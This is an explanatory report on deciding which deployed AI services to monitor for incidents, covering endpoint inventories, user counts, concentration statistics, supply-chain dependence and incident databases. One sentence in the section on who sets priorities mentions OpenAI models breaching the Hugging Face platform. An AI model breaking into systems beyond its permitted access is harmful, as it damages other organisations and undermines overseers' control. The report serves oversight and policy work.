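# Deciding which deployed AI services to monitor most closely for incidents

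## What an AI endpoint is and why incident monitoring needs priorities

AI incident monitoring means watching AI systems after release for events in which they harm people, property or the environment. Developers test their models before release, but tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks, unanticipated uses and emergent behaviour as sources of failure that may not appear until a system is in use.

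The same model can answer questions in a phone app, draft replies in a company's customer-service software and run on a private server at the same time, so there are many services to monitor. Staff are scarce by comparison. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to demand documents from the developers of advanced models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. The unit in charge had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Monitoring teams have to decide which services to examine closely and which to leave until someone complains.

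### Endpoints, operators and models

An endpoint is an app, server or programming interface (API) through which people or software use a deployed AI model. An API lets one company's software send requests to another's. The operator is the organisation that runs the endpoint, whether or not it developed the model. Software engineers often use "endpoint" to mean a single request address on a server. In *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on a decoy model server, the address that lists the installed models and the address that deletes one are separate endpoints. The whole server is a more useful unit for incident monitoring because one operator configures and can fix it.

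Suppose a developer trains a model and uses it to run a chat app for the public. The developer also offers an API, which a tutoring company uses to build a homework helper for schoolchildren. A cloud company resells the model from its own machines to business customers. This one model has at least four endpoints (the chat app, the API, the homework helper and the cloud platform) and three operators, only one of which trained it.

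Each operator sees something different. In the chat app, the developer can follow a whole conversation and may notice a user who comes back every night in worse distress. Through the API, the developer receives requests from the tutoring company's software and may be unable to tell one pupil from another. Depending on the contract, requests to the cloud company might never reach the developer. Sidhu and colleagues write that the signs of an incident are scattered among developers, cloud providers and app makers, and that no single organisation sees all of them. They also compared the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered downstream attribution, such as watermarks that link an output to the model that produced it. Companies may do more than they publish.

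Faults can also occur at different levels. If the model gets drug doses wrong, the error will appear on every route, and the model needs examining. If the cloud company leaves out a filter that the chat app has, the harm is concentrated at the cloud company's endpoint, and an average over all uses of the model would hide it. If a developer leaves user complaints unread, the fault lies with the company and affects every model it sells.

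### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches it.

Definitions of "incident" vary, so a reader comparing two tallies has to check which events each one includes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents but exclude hazards, which are flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. Sidhu and colleagues add that nobody has agreed whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people a little, counts as one incident or many.

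Engineers who keep AI services running use "incident" in yet another sense. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analyzes 156 high-severity incidents from between April and June 2025, about 74% of which involved the error code that a server returns when it fails internally. The paper is useful for understanding outages, but a server can promptly return dangerous advice without producing that error.

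Near misses matter for monitoring because they are probably far more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI. If it is similar to the ratio in hospitals, an operator that records only harmful incidents misses most of the evidence about what is going wrong.

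### Looking for incidents and telling someone about them

Monitoring means looking for incidents, as an operator does when it scans conversations for signs of self-harm. It differs from reporting, which means telling someone about an incident, as when a parent writes to the operator about a child's chats.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups can choose to report incidents, following set guidelines. Citizen reporting comes from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Wei and Heim (2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted mandatory reporting rules specific to general-purpose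 AI.

A harm gets reported only if someone notices it, connects it with an AI system, knows where to complain and thinks complaining is worth the trouble. Many harms go unnoticed. A job applicant wrongly screened out by a model, for example, sees only a rejection letter. People who do complain tend to go to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem took it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. If users of AI behave the same way, the tutoring company in the example would hear about most of the trouble with its homework helper, the developer would hear about some of it, and a regulator would hear about very little.

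The design of a reporting channel also changes how much comes through it. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and broke the design into seven choices:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the channel takes safety, security or rights incidents
- whether it takes hazards and near misses or only harm
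- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next

Wei and Heim's central finding is that learning and accountability favor opposite choices about incident reporting, because people who expect a fine have reason not to report incidents. American aviation addressed this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because they have been reluctant to share technical information.

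Automated monitors don't catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These were production incidents of the kind engineers handle, which should be easier for a machine to detect. Automated monitors probably miss more of the harm that unfolds in a user's life after the conversation ends.

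An endpoint with no reported incidents may be safe, or nobody may have looked at it. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow a rule from disease surveillance. They label a harm with no recorded cases "no evidenced occurrence" and attribute the lack of records to the limits of detection and reporting.

### Why a raw count of incidents misleads

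Suppose reports do arrive and someone adds them up for each endpoint. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, both object to using these totals because a raw count mixes at least three separate quantities.

One of them is exposure, the number of opportunities for a given harm to occur. The right unit depends on the harm. For bad advice about suicide it is the number of conversations in which someone raises the subject, which is a tiny part of all conversations. Another is the harm rate, the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The last is the chance that a harmful event gets reported, which varies with press attention, the kind of victim and the ease of complaining. In simplified form:

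reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

The left-hand side alone isn't enough to work out the harm rate, because reports could double if any term on the right doubled.

This example compares two hypothetical endpoints over one month. Endpoint A is a large general chat app that is often in the news. Endpoint B is a small companion app whose users rarely tell anyone about it.

| | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
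|---|---|---|
| Exposure (relevant conversations) | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Harm rate | 2 per 100,000 | 50 per 100,000 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of being reported | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 20 | 2 |

Endpoint A has ten times as many reports as endpoint B, but a conversation on B is 25 times as likely to end in harm. A regulator that allocated effort by the number of reports would spend nearly all of it on A and might dismiss B's two complaints as noise.

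Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations involved chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support about them. They estimated 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. But the total number of conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the harm rate fell from roughly 60% to roughly a third even though the number of failures rose.

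The public record in the AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, gave a different impression. The researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise in entries. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or broad accounts that covered many users at once.

The estimates are rough because they rest largely on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. They also count unsatisfactory replies rather than injuries. When the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, they found a 58.6% probability that exposure had risen while the harm rate fell, and a 9.8% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were too close to classify. The fall in the harm rate is therefore likely but far from certain. The gap between a dozen entries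 and millions of conversations is more certain, since it would still be enormous if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

Exposure is seldom as easy to measure as it is for self-driving cars, for which California holds records of miles driven and requires companies to report collisions. Even for these cars, Abraham and colleagues found that incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the news reports that the AI Incident Database collects.

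### Expected harm

The harm rate alone does not settle where to look either. Endpoint B is more dangerous per conversation, but A still produces twice as many harmful events. A parent choosing an app for a child should care about the rate. A regulator trying to reduce harm across a whole country should care about the total, and also about how bad each event is. That takes one more quantity, the severity weight: a number for how much one harmful event counts against another. The basic relation is then:

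expected harm = exposure × harm rate × severity weight

"Expected" here means the statistical average over possible outcomes. If an endpoint can cause several kinds of harm, the analyst calculates the product for each kind and adds the results.

Suppose the typical event at A is a small financial loss, with a weight of 1, and the typical event at B is a mental-health crisis that needs treatment, with a weight of 5. Expected harm is then 200 for A and 500 for B, so B moves to the top. Any weight above 2 for B gives the same order, so people who disagree about whether a crisis is five or fifty times as bad as a small loss can still agree on which endpoint to watch first.

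The relation no longer includes the chance of being reported, because that chance affects what an observer knows about the harm but not the amount of harm. The three remaining terms are all hard to obtain, and for most endpoints no outsider has a direct measurement of any of them.

### Who sets the priorities

Regulators want to know where to use their limited staff and legal powers, and to learn of serious problems early. On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter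 #115*. One source of impatience was OpenAI models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

A model developer wants early warning of faults that will recur wherever its model runs, without overwhelming its reviewers with false alarms. The tutoring company cares mainly about its own pupils and knows things about them that the developer does not, such as their ages. Outside researchers usually have no access to conversation logs and want figures they can compare across companies. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in industry, government, civil society and research, and found that they commonly wanted to know which harms are growing and which are relevant to their own setting. These aims can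 produce different rankings from the same data. For example, the homework helper may be the tutoring company's only concern but a negligible part of the developer's traffic.

No regulator appears to publish a ranking of endpoints. The closest equivalent in EU law is a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish and update. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than a set amount of computation. If the model in the example were on the list, it would have a single entry that did not distinguish between the chat app, the homework helper and the cloud platform.

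## Listing endpoints and measuring how much each is used

An inventory for incident monitoring needs a separate row for each endpoint. The row should list the operator, the model and version, the countries and groups of people the endpoint serves, and an estimate of how much they use it. The simplest way to begin is to choose a model, list every route by which its developer sells or releases it, and then look for the companies that build on each route.

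### Kinds of endpoint and who can see into them

What an operator can report depends on its place in the supply chain. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) distinguish the model host, whose machines run the model and answer requests, from the application developer, who builds the product people use. OpenAI does both jobs for ChatGPT, whereas Mistral's Large model runs on Microsoft's Azure servers and other companies build applications with it.

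A developer's own app is the easiest endpoint to list and observe, because the same company trained the model, runs it, and holds the accounts and conversations. The company still learns little about what happens after a conversation, since a user who acts on bad tax advice may never come back to mention it.

The customers of a developer's API are mostly other companies and programmers. The developer can list these customers, and if it hosts the model itself, its machines process every prompt, but only the customer knows who is typing. Stein and colleagues note that application developers and their users often expect the host to respect their privacy, although a host may process the traffic anonymously for safety monitoring.

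A cloud reseller adds another company between an AI developer and its users. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to Anthropic's Claude. Bedrock customers have accounts with Amazon, so Anthropic largely depends on Amazon to count them.

Open-weight models are harder to follow because anyone can download the published parameters and offer the model to the public. Replicate, for instance, runs Meta's Llama models behind its own API. Copies may also circulate under other names. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. An analyst who searched only the original developers'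 pages would miss a good part of the downloads.

Finally, a company, a hospital or a hobbyist can run an open-weight model on a private server. Stein and colleagues describe these hosts as small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect data from them at scale. Internet scans can find servers that accept requests from anyone, like the decoy in the *OllamaDrama* study, but they miss servers behind a company firewall. A scan therefore gives a minimum count, made up mostly of badly secured machines.

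This table shows who could supply each kind of information, if they chose to collect it:

| Endpoint | Can count the users | Can read the content | Most likely to hear of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's API | Customer (the developer sees only accounts) | Customer and developer | Customer |
| Cloud reseller | Customer (the cloud company sees only accounts) | Customer and cloud company | Customer |
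| Hosted open-weight model | Application developer (the host sees only accounts) | Application developer and host | Application developer |
| Self-hosted server | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server | Whoever runs the server, or nobody |

Contracts can further limit what the host can review. Some business customers buy "zero data retention", under which the host keeps no prompts or replies after answering. The host can still count requests and run an automatic filter while it processes each one, but it cannot reread a conversation after a complaint or search last month's traffic for a problem it discovered today. If the customer keeps no logs either, nobody can reconstruct the incident. The inventory should therefore record the retention terms for each endpoint.

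A regulator has to ask different kinds of companies for different data. Stein and colleagues suggest asking hosts for their total volume of requests, broken down by region and economic sector, and asking application developers what people use their products for, such as therapy or screening CVs. They warn that companies may regard these breakdowns as commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to find gaps in the market.

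### Keeping the list stable

The US government already keeps a broadly similar list of AI uses in its own agencies. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The list grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then to 3,611, and individual systems proved very hard to follow from year to year.

Systems were hard to track from year to year mainly because they had no permanent identifiers. The 2024 file had no identifier column. The 2025 file had one, but it was blank for 704 entries and its format differed from 2023. Agencies also renamed systems. The researchers first linked entries with identical identifiers or matching titles, then used a program to score the similarity of the rest and checked the likely matches by hand. They matched 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025, equal to about 62% of the 2024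 list, but could follow only 150 systems through all three years. An unmatched entry might be a system that an agency had shut down, or one that it had renamed, merged or split, so readers can't tell from the inventory how many systems the agencies retired.

Classifications changed too. Of the matched systems, agencies had classified 272 in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 a new "high-impact" category replaced that label, and 44 of the 272 fell outside it. Agencies had to answer questions about monitoring, impact assessments and appeals only for high-impact systems. For 18 of the 28 systems that went straight to "not high-impact", agencies gave no reason. Agencies could also disagree about the same tool. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons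 did not.

In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, but it left that question blank in its 2025 entry. The most common tools were reported in the least detail. Thirty-seven of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file on off-the-shelf AI, which had no questions about the data those uses involved or who oversaw them.

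Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, versioned records and a stated reason for every reclassification. An inventory of endpoints needs these even more, because commercial products change faster than government programmes. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of Similarweb's web-traffic estimates, contains an example. In September and October 2026, Microsoft moved its consumer Copilot from one web address to another. An analyst who tracked only the old address would have seen visits fall by 52% in October, although total visits to the two addresses were level at about 80 million.

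A monthly check of the list seems sensible for the busiest endpoints, and it would match the way most companies count their users. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep registries of advanced models and require developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. It compares these with registers in other industries, such as the American database that gives each medical device a unique identifier. Twice a year may be enough for facts about a model, such as its size and training data, but it would have been too slow for Copilot's change of address.

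### Counting users

Once the list is in place, the analyst needs a measure of use for each row. The most detailed proposal is in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a prompt or uploading a document. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article or receive a decision that a model helped to make. Almost every internet user is exposed indirectly to the big models, so a wider definition would not distinguish one model from another.

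The narrow definition of reach leaves out people whom a system can harm even though they don't use it. If 50 staff use a recruitment system to assess a million applicants, its reach is 50, although the model could wrongly screen out any of the applicants. For systems like this, the inventory also needs to record how many people the outputs affect.

Röttger and colleagues propose three counts, where N is a number of requests and T a period of time:

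- registered users who send more than N requests to the model within T
- unique IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that send more than N requests within T, for apps that need no account
- API users who make more than N requests to the model within T

The researchers suggest a month for T. N should be more than 1, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The number of registered users is the most reliable measure, because one account usually means one person. IP addresses are less reliable. They can overcount users when one person connects from home, from a phone and through a privacy service, or undercount them when a whole school shares one connection. For APIs, they prefer to count users rather than keys or requests, because one user can create many keys and send millions of requests.

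API counts have a much larger error. A company that builds an app on a model may appear to the host as one user, however many people use the app. Röttger and colleagues write that the resulting underestimate is hard to quantify and may sometimes be large. They propose that every operator above a certain size report how many users it has, whether or not it developed the model, and that the regulator add up the reports for each model.

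The model from the earlier example shows how this works. Suppose these are its figures for one month:

| Endpoint | Count | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app, with an account | Registered users | 900,000 |
| Chat app, without an account | IP addresses | 100,000 |
| Developer's API | API users | 2,000 |
| Homework helper | Registered users | 40,000 |
| Cloud platform | API users | 5,000 |
| Total | | 1,047,000 |

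The developer alone would have reported 1,002,000 users, counting the tutoring company as one. The homework helper's own report adds 40,000 pupils. The cloud platform's count of 5,000 users probably leaves out many more people, because some of those users will have built apps that are too small to report.

The total also counts some people more than once. A pupil who uses both the homework helper and the chat app appears twice, as does a programmer who uses the chat app and the API. The tutoring company is counted as an API user alongside its pupils. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible. That is clearly right for the tutoring company, which adds one user to its 40,000 pupils. Overlap between products is harder to dismiss without data, but it would have little effect in this example. If 30,000 of the pupils also used the chat app, the total would be about 3% too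 high.

A bigger problem for setting priorities is that, under the proposal, each company would file one line per model, with separate columns for the three counts. A company with two apps on the same model could report them together, and a regulator could not tell whether the users were schoolchildren or accountants. Companies could file one line per endpoint on the same form with little extra work.

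Röttger and colleagues expect a few large providers to account for most use and many small ones to share the rest. They suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would exempt small operators and, they think, cover hundreds of providers. Nobody can set the threshold precisely until some reports have come in, so they propose that reporting begin a few months before the numbers have any legal consequences.

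Even a perfect count of users would not measure exposure, since the researchers assume that they can know nothing about the content of conversations.

### Estimating use without operators' data

Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows a regulator to demand these counts. Researchers and journalists can't demand them, so they have to rely on public numbers, such as downloads from Hugging Face, stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, Google searches and mentions in the news.

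Röttger and colleagues reject all of these as measures of reach. A download count does not show how many people use a model in a given month, and a cumulative count never falls, so it can't show when people stop using the model. Most public numbers cannot separate the EU from the rest of the world. Downloads and stars are no help with closed models, whose parameters outsiders cannot download. Forum posts and social media mentions are easy to inflate. The researchers also reject surveys, because few ChatGPT users know which version of which model answered them, and a regulator would have to repeat a large survey every month or so.

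Longpre and colleagues call filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure of how widely people adopt open models. Raw counts need filtering because they include downloads by automatic processes that don't use the model for anything. For example, the program vLLM downloads a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day, drop models with fewer than 200 downloads, and in many of their analyses ignore downloads of any model more than a year old.

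Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used less filtered data on about 1,500 language models and acknowledged errors in both directions. Bots and automated tests inflate the download counts, especially for small models. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers, and some downloads go through other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand defend the data mainly by arguing that the other available measures show the same trends.

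Downloads and usage give the same ranking for China and the United States. By March 2026 Chinese open models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American ones 723 million. Chinese models also led on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, with 72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.) The two measures agree less on individual families of models. Alibaba's Qwen had the most downloads, with 942 million, and Meta's Llama was second with 476 million, but the leaders on OpenRouter were DeepSeek with 31.1% of tokens and Xiaomi with 27.2%. Llama's share was recorded as zero because OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most used open models each month, and no Llama model was among them.

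Model size may be part of the explanation. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Many of these can run on a good laptop, where no hosting company sees the traffic. Larger models need expensive hardware, so people are more likely to use them through a service like OpenRouter.

OpenRouter's own data are also disputed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, describes them as representative of how people use language models, both open and closed. Longpre and colleagues considered using the data but decided against it, because OpenRouter's users and selection of models are limited and the figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. Their objection is persuasive for business use in particular, since a bank with a direct contract for a model doesn't need an intermediary.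 The public figures for individual apps are also incomplete because some apps do not let OpenRouter display their usage, as *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes.

Another approach is to look for traces that users leave in their own work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the models that researchers used. In 2026, 44.0% of papers that relied on a single family of models used an open-weight one. Use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026 while use of Chinese models rose, which matches OpenRouter's data better than it matches the cumulative downloads. However, scientists' choices may not carry over to hospitals or call centres.

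The two sides want usage figures for different purposes. A regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a legal threshold needs the number of people in the EU who used it in a particular month, and Röttger and colleagues are right that downloads can't provide that. An analyst deciding which of 500 open models deserves a closer look often needs only an order of magnitude. The analyst can be fairly confident in an estimate when downloads and tokens agree, but the inventory should show a range when they disagree as badly as they do for Llama.

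### Current figures for consumers and businesses

Consumer chat apps have the best public data, although the numbers depend heavily on the measure. This table gives recent figures for the three largest. The visit and visitor counts are Similarweb's estimates, compiled by Momentic, which also gives OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT. The company figure for Gemini is from SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

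| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, October 2026 | 6.05 billion | 2.64 billion | 1.25 billion |
| Unique web visitors, September 2026 | 493 million | 313 million | 119 million |
| Users according to the company | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1 billion a month (August 2026) | No current figure |

ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as its website has monthly visitors. Most of the difference is probably people who use the phone app, which web data leave out. The companies' own figures are not comparable with each other either. 林 (2026) explains in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once, while a weekly count is a better guide to habit. Google's figure of a billion Gemini users also excludes AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs.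 An inventory would list each of those as a separate endpoint.

A person who visits both ChatGPT and Gemini counts as a visitor to each, so adding the three sites' unique-visitor figures would overstate the number of people. OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* avoids this by estimating total visitors to the three sites, counting anyone who visits more than one of them only once. This is a useful precedent for officials who have no data from the companies.

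Whether a product has more than half the market can also depend on the measure. Hale (2026) reported ChatGPT's drop in June, in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. According to 林, the underlying data, from the research firm Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the market for AI assistant apps at the end of May. Momentic's figure for web visits in May was 53.7%. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* makes the general point that the data can't be reduced to a single market share.

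National regulators should look at national figures. In September 2026, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy, with 44.8% of visits to ChatGPT's 43.5%. In Russia, DeepSeek had nearly a third of visits to the seven assistants that Momentic tracks, compared with 3.5% worldwide in October.

Business use is much harder to measure. Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that Anthropic's API business brings in about 45% of its revenue, and that visits to Claude's website do not measure it. Revenue does not measure how many people a service reaches either. A coding company may spend millions of dollars on requests for a few thousand programmers, while a customer-service bot may reach far more people for less money. Until hosts break down their traffic by sector, as Stein and colleagues suggest, the inventory will have to leave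 reach blank for many business endpoints or use a guess, which should at least be labeled as one.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration statistics summarise how unevenly use is spread across endpoints. The simplest is the top-k share, the sum of the k largest market shares. For example, the top-3 share is the fraction of recorded use that a regulator would cover by watching the three most-used endpoints.

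The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every share into account but gives the large ones much more weight. If the shares in percent are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, then:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny competitors, to 10,000, when one company has everything. Some researchers divide by 10,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. This table works out the index for web visits to the seven assistants in October 2026, using Momentic's shares:

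| Assistant | Share of visits (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6 | 3,203.6 |
| Gemini | 24.7 | 610.1 |
| Claude | 11.7 | 136.9 |
| DeepSeek | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Grok | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Perplexity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| HHI | | about 3,968 |

The top three assistants have a 93.0% share. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives about 2.5, so the market is as concentrated as one with two and a half equal competitors. ChatGPT accounts for about 81% of the HHI. The four smallest assistants add almost nothing to it, though they had 745 million visits between them.

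Both statistics depend on which endpoints are in the table. Momentic leaves out companion apps such as Character.AI, assistants inside other products, such as Meta AI, and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao. If one missing assistant had as many visits as Gemini, the HHI would fall to about 2,950 and the top-3 share to 85%. The omissions matter more for incident monitoring than the size of these changes would indicate, because companion apps could plausibly have high harm rates. A regulator that relied on this table could believe it had covered 93% of use without having looked at any companion apps.

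Longpre and colleagues also use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one participant has everything. They explain that the HHI emphasises the leaders, while the Gini coefficient takes in the whole distribution. The two can move in opposite directions, so an analyst who reports only one can miss a change that the other shows. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of business relationships between AI companies, found that the Gini coefficient and the inverse of the HHI had both risen over time, which means that inequality rose while concentration fell. This can happen when many small companies enter a market, since they make the distribution more unequal while taking a little share from the leaders.

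### Many firms depending on one supplier

A count of users can also miss concentration higher up the supply chain. Suppose 300 banks use the same model, through its API, to help decide who gets a loan. The developer sees 300 users, far fewer than a popular chat app has, and each bank looks like a separate endpoint with a few dozen staff. But if an update causes the model to treat some applicants unfairly, it could do so at all 300 banks in the same week, and the user count would include none of those applicants.

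The best evidence on this comes from finance. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, draws on surveys by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their model providers, the top three made up 44% of the answers, up from 18% two years earlier. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

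These figures show growing dependence but give little information about its consequences. The 44% is a share of the providers that firms named, so a supplier of a minor writing tool counts as much as the supplier of a system that approves loans. Of the uses that suppliers had implemented, firms rated only about 16% as highly material to their business. The survey is also two years old, and this market changes quickly.

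The Financial Stability Board therefore considers criticality and substitutability as well as how many firms share a supplier. Criticality is whether a failure would seriously impair a firm's critical operations, and substitutability is whether the firm could switch to another supplier. The Board's suggested indicators include the number of critical services that depend on one provider and the cost and time of switching. When it surveyed its members, it found that only a few authorities were assessing criticality and little evidence that any had looked at substitutability in depth.

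Customers can also find it hard to tell that they share a supplier. Two banks may buy chatbots from different vendors and believe that they have spread their risk, when both vendors rent the same model from the same cloud company. An analyst can spot this if the inventory records each endpoint's model and host as well as its operator. The analyst can then group the rows by model, count how many endpoints would fail together, and add up the people affected.

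A plain count like this will probably understate the problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* measured concentration by the number of relationships each company had, and notes that weighting companies by revenue would likely produce a higher figure. Similarly, a model behind ten hospital systems deserves more attention than one behind ten birthday-card apps, so the analyst should mark which endpoints are used for critical work before comparing the totals.

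## Finding where harm is concentrated

Usage is a fair guide to where large totals of harm can build up, but harm rates differ between endpoints. Ranking endpoints by number of users therefore misses small services with vulnerable users and single features that go badly wrong. Hardly any operator publishes its harm rates, so the evidence on how much they differ comes from databases of reported incidents, estimates that researchers have pieced together, and a few well-documented cases.

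### Which companies the incident databases name

Two public databases supply most of the figures. Volunteers send news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, where human editors group them into incidents. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to identify stories that describe an incident. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by kind of harm, severity and developer.

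*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies appear most often in these records. An earlier version of the MIT tracker listed the ten developers named most often since 2015, with OpenAI first at 14% of incidents and Meta second at 10%. OpenAI's count rose steeply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These patterns suggest that harm increases with usage.

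But more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth, and in the earlier MIT figures, which go back further, almost half did. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but leave out the tools the scammers used. Gaps this large can change a ranking. Suppose 20 out of 100 incidents are attributed to company A, 10 to company B and 35 to nobody. If B's tools were behind 18 of the 35, B would have 28 incidents, while A might still have only 20.

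The missing names are probably not random either. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read and coded 499 incidents by hand. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, and most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. A victim of a fake video has no way of knowing which model made it. When reports did identify a tool for making fake nudes, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Self-hosted open models, which are the hardest endpoints to list, may therefore account for a good part of the unknown third.

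News coverage distorts the record in other ways. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it enters a database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and report it, and then the database's editors or software must find the report and accept it as an incident. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2% would get through all six. An incident is much more likely to get through if it involves an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral than if it involves a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

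Companies could fill some of the gaps but seldom do. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to American securities filings and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. A likely reason, given in a note from the AI Incident Database, is that a company that documents harm also records grounds for suing it. Publishing can also make careful companies look worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

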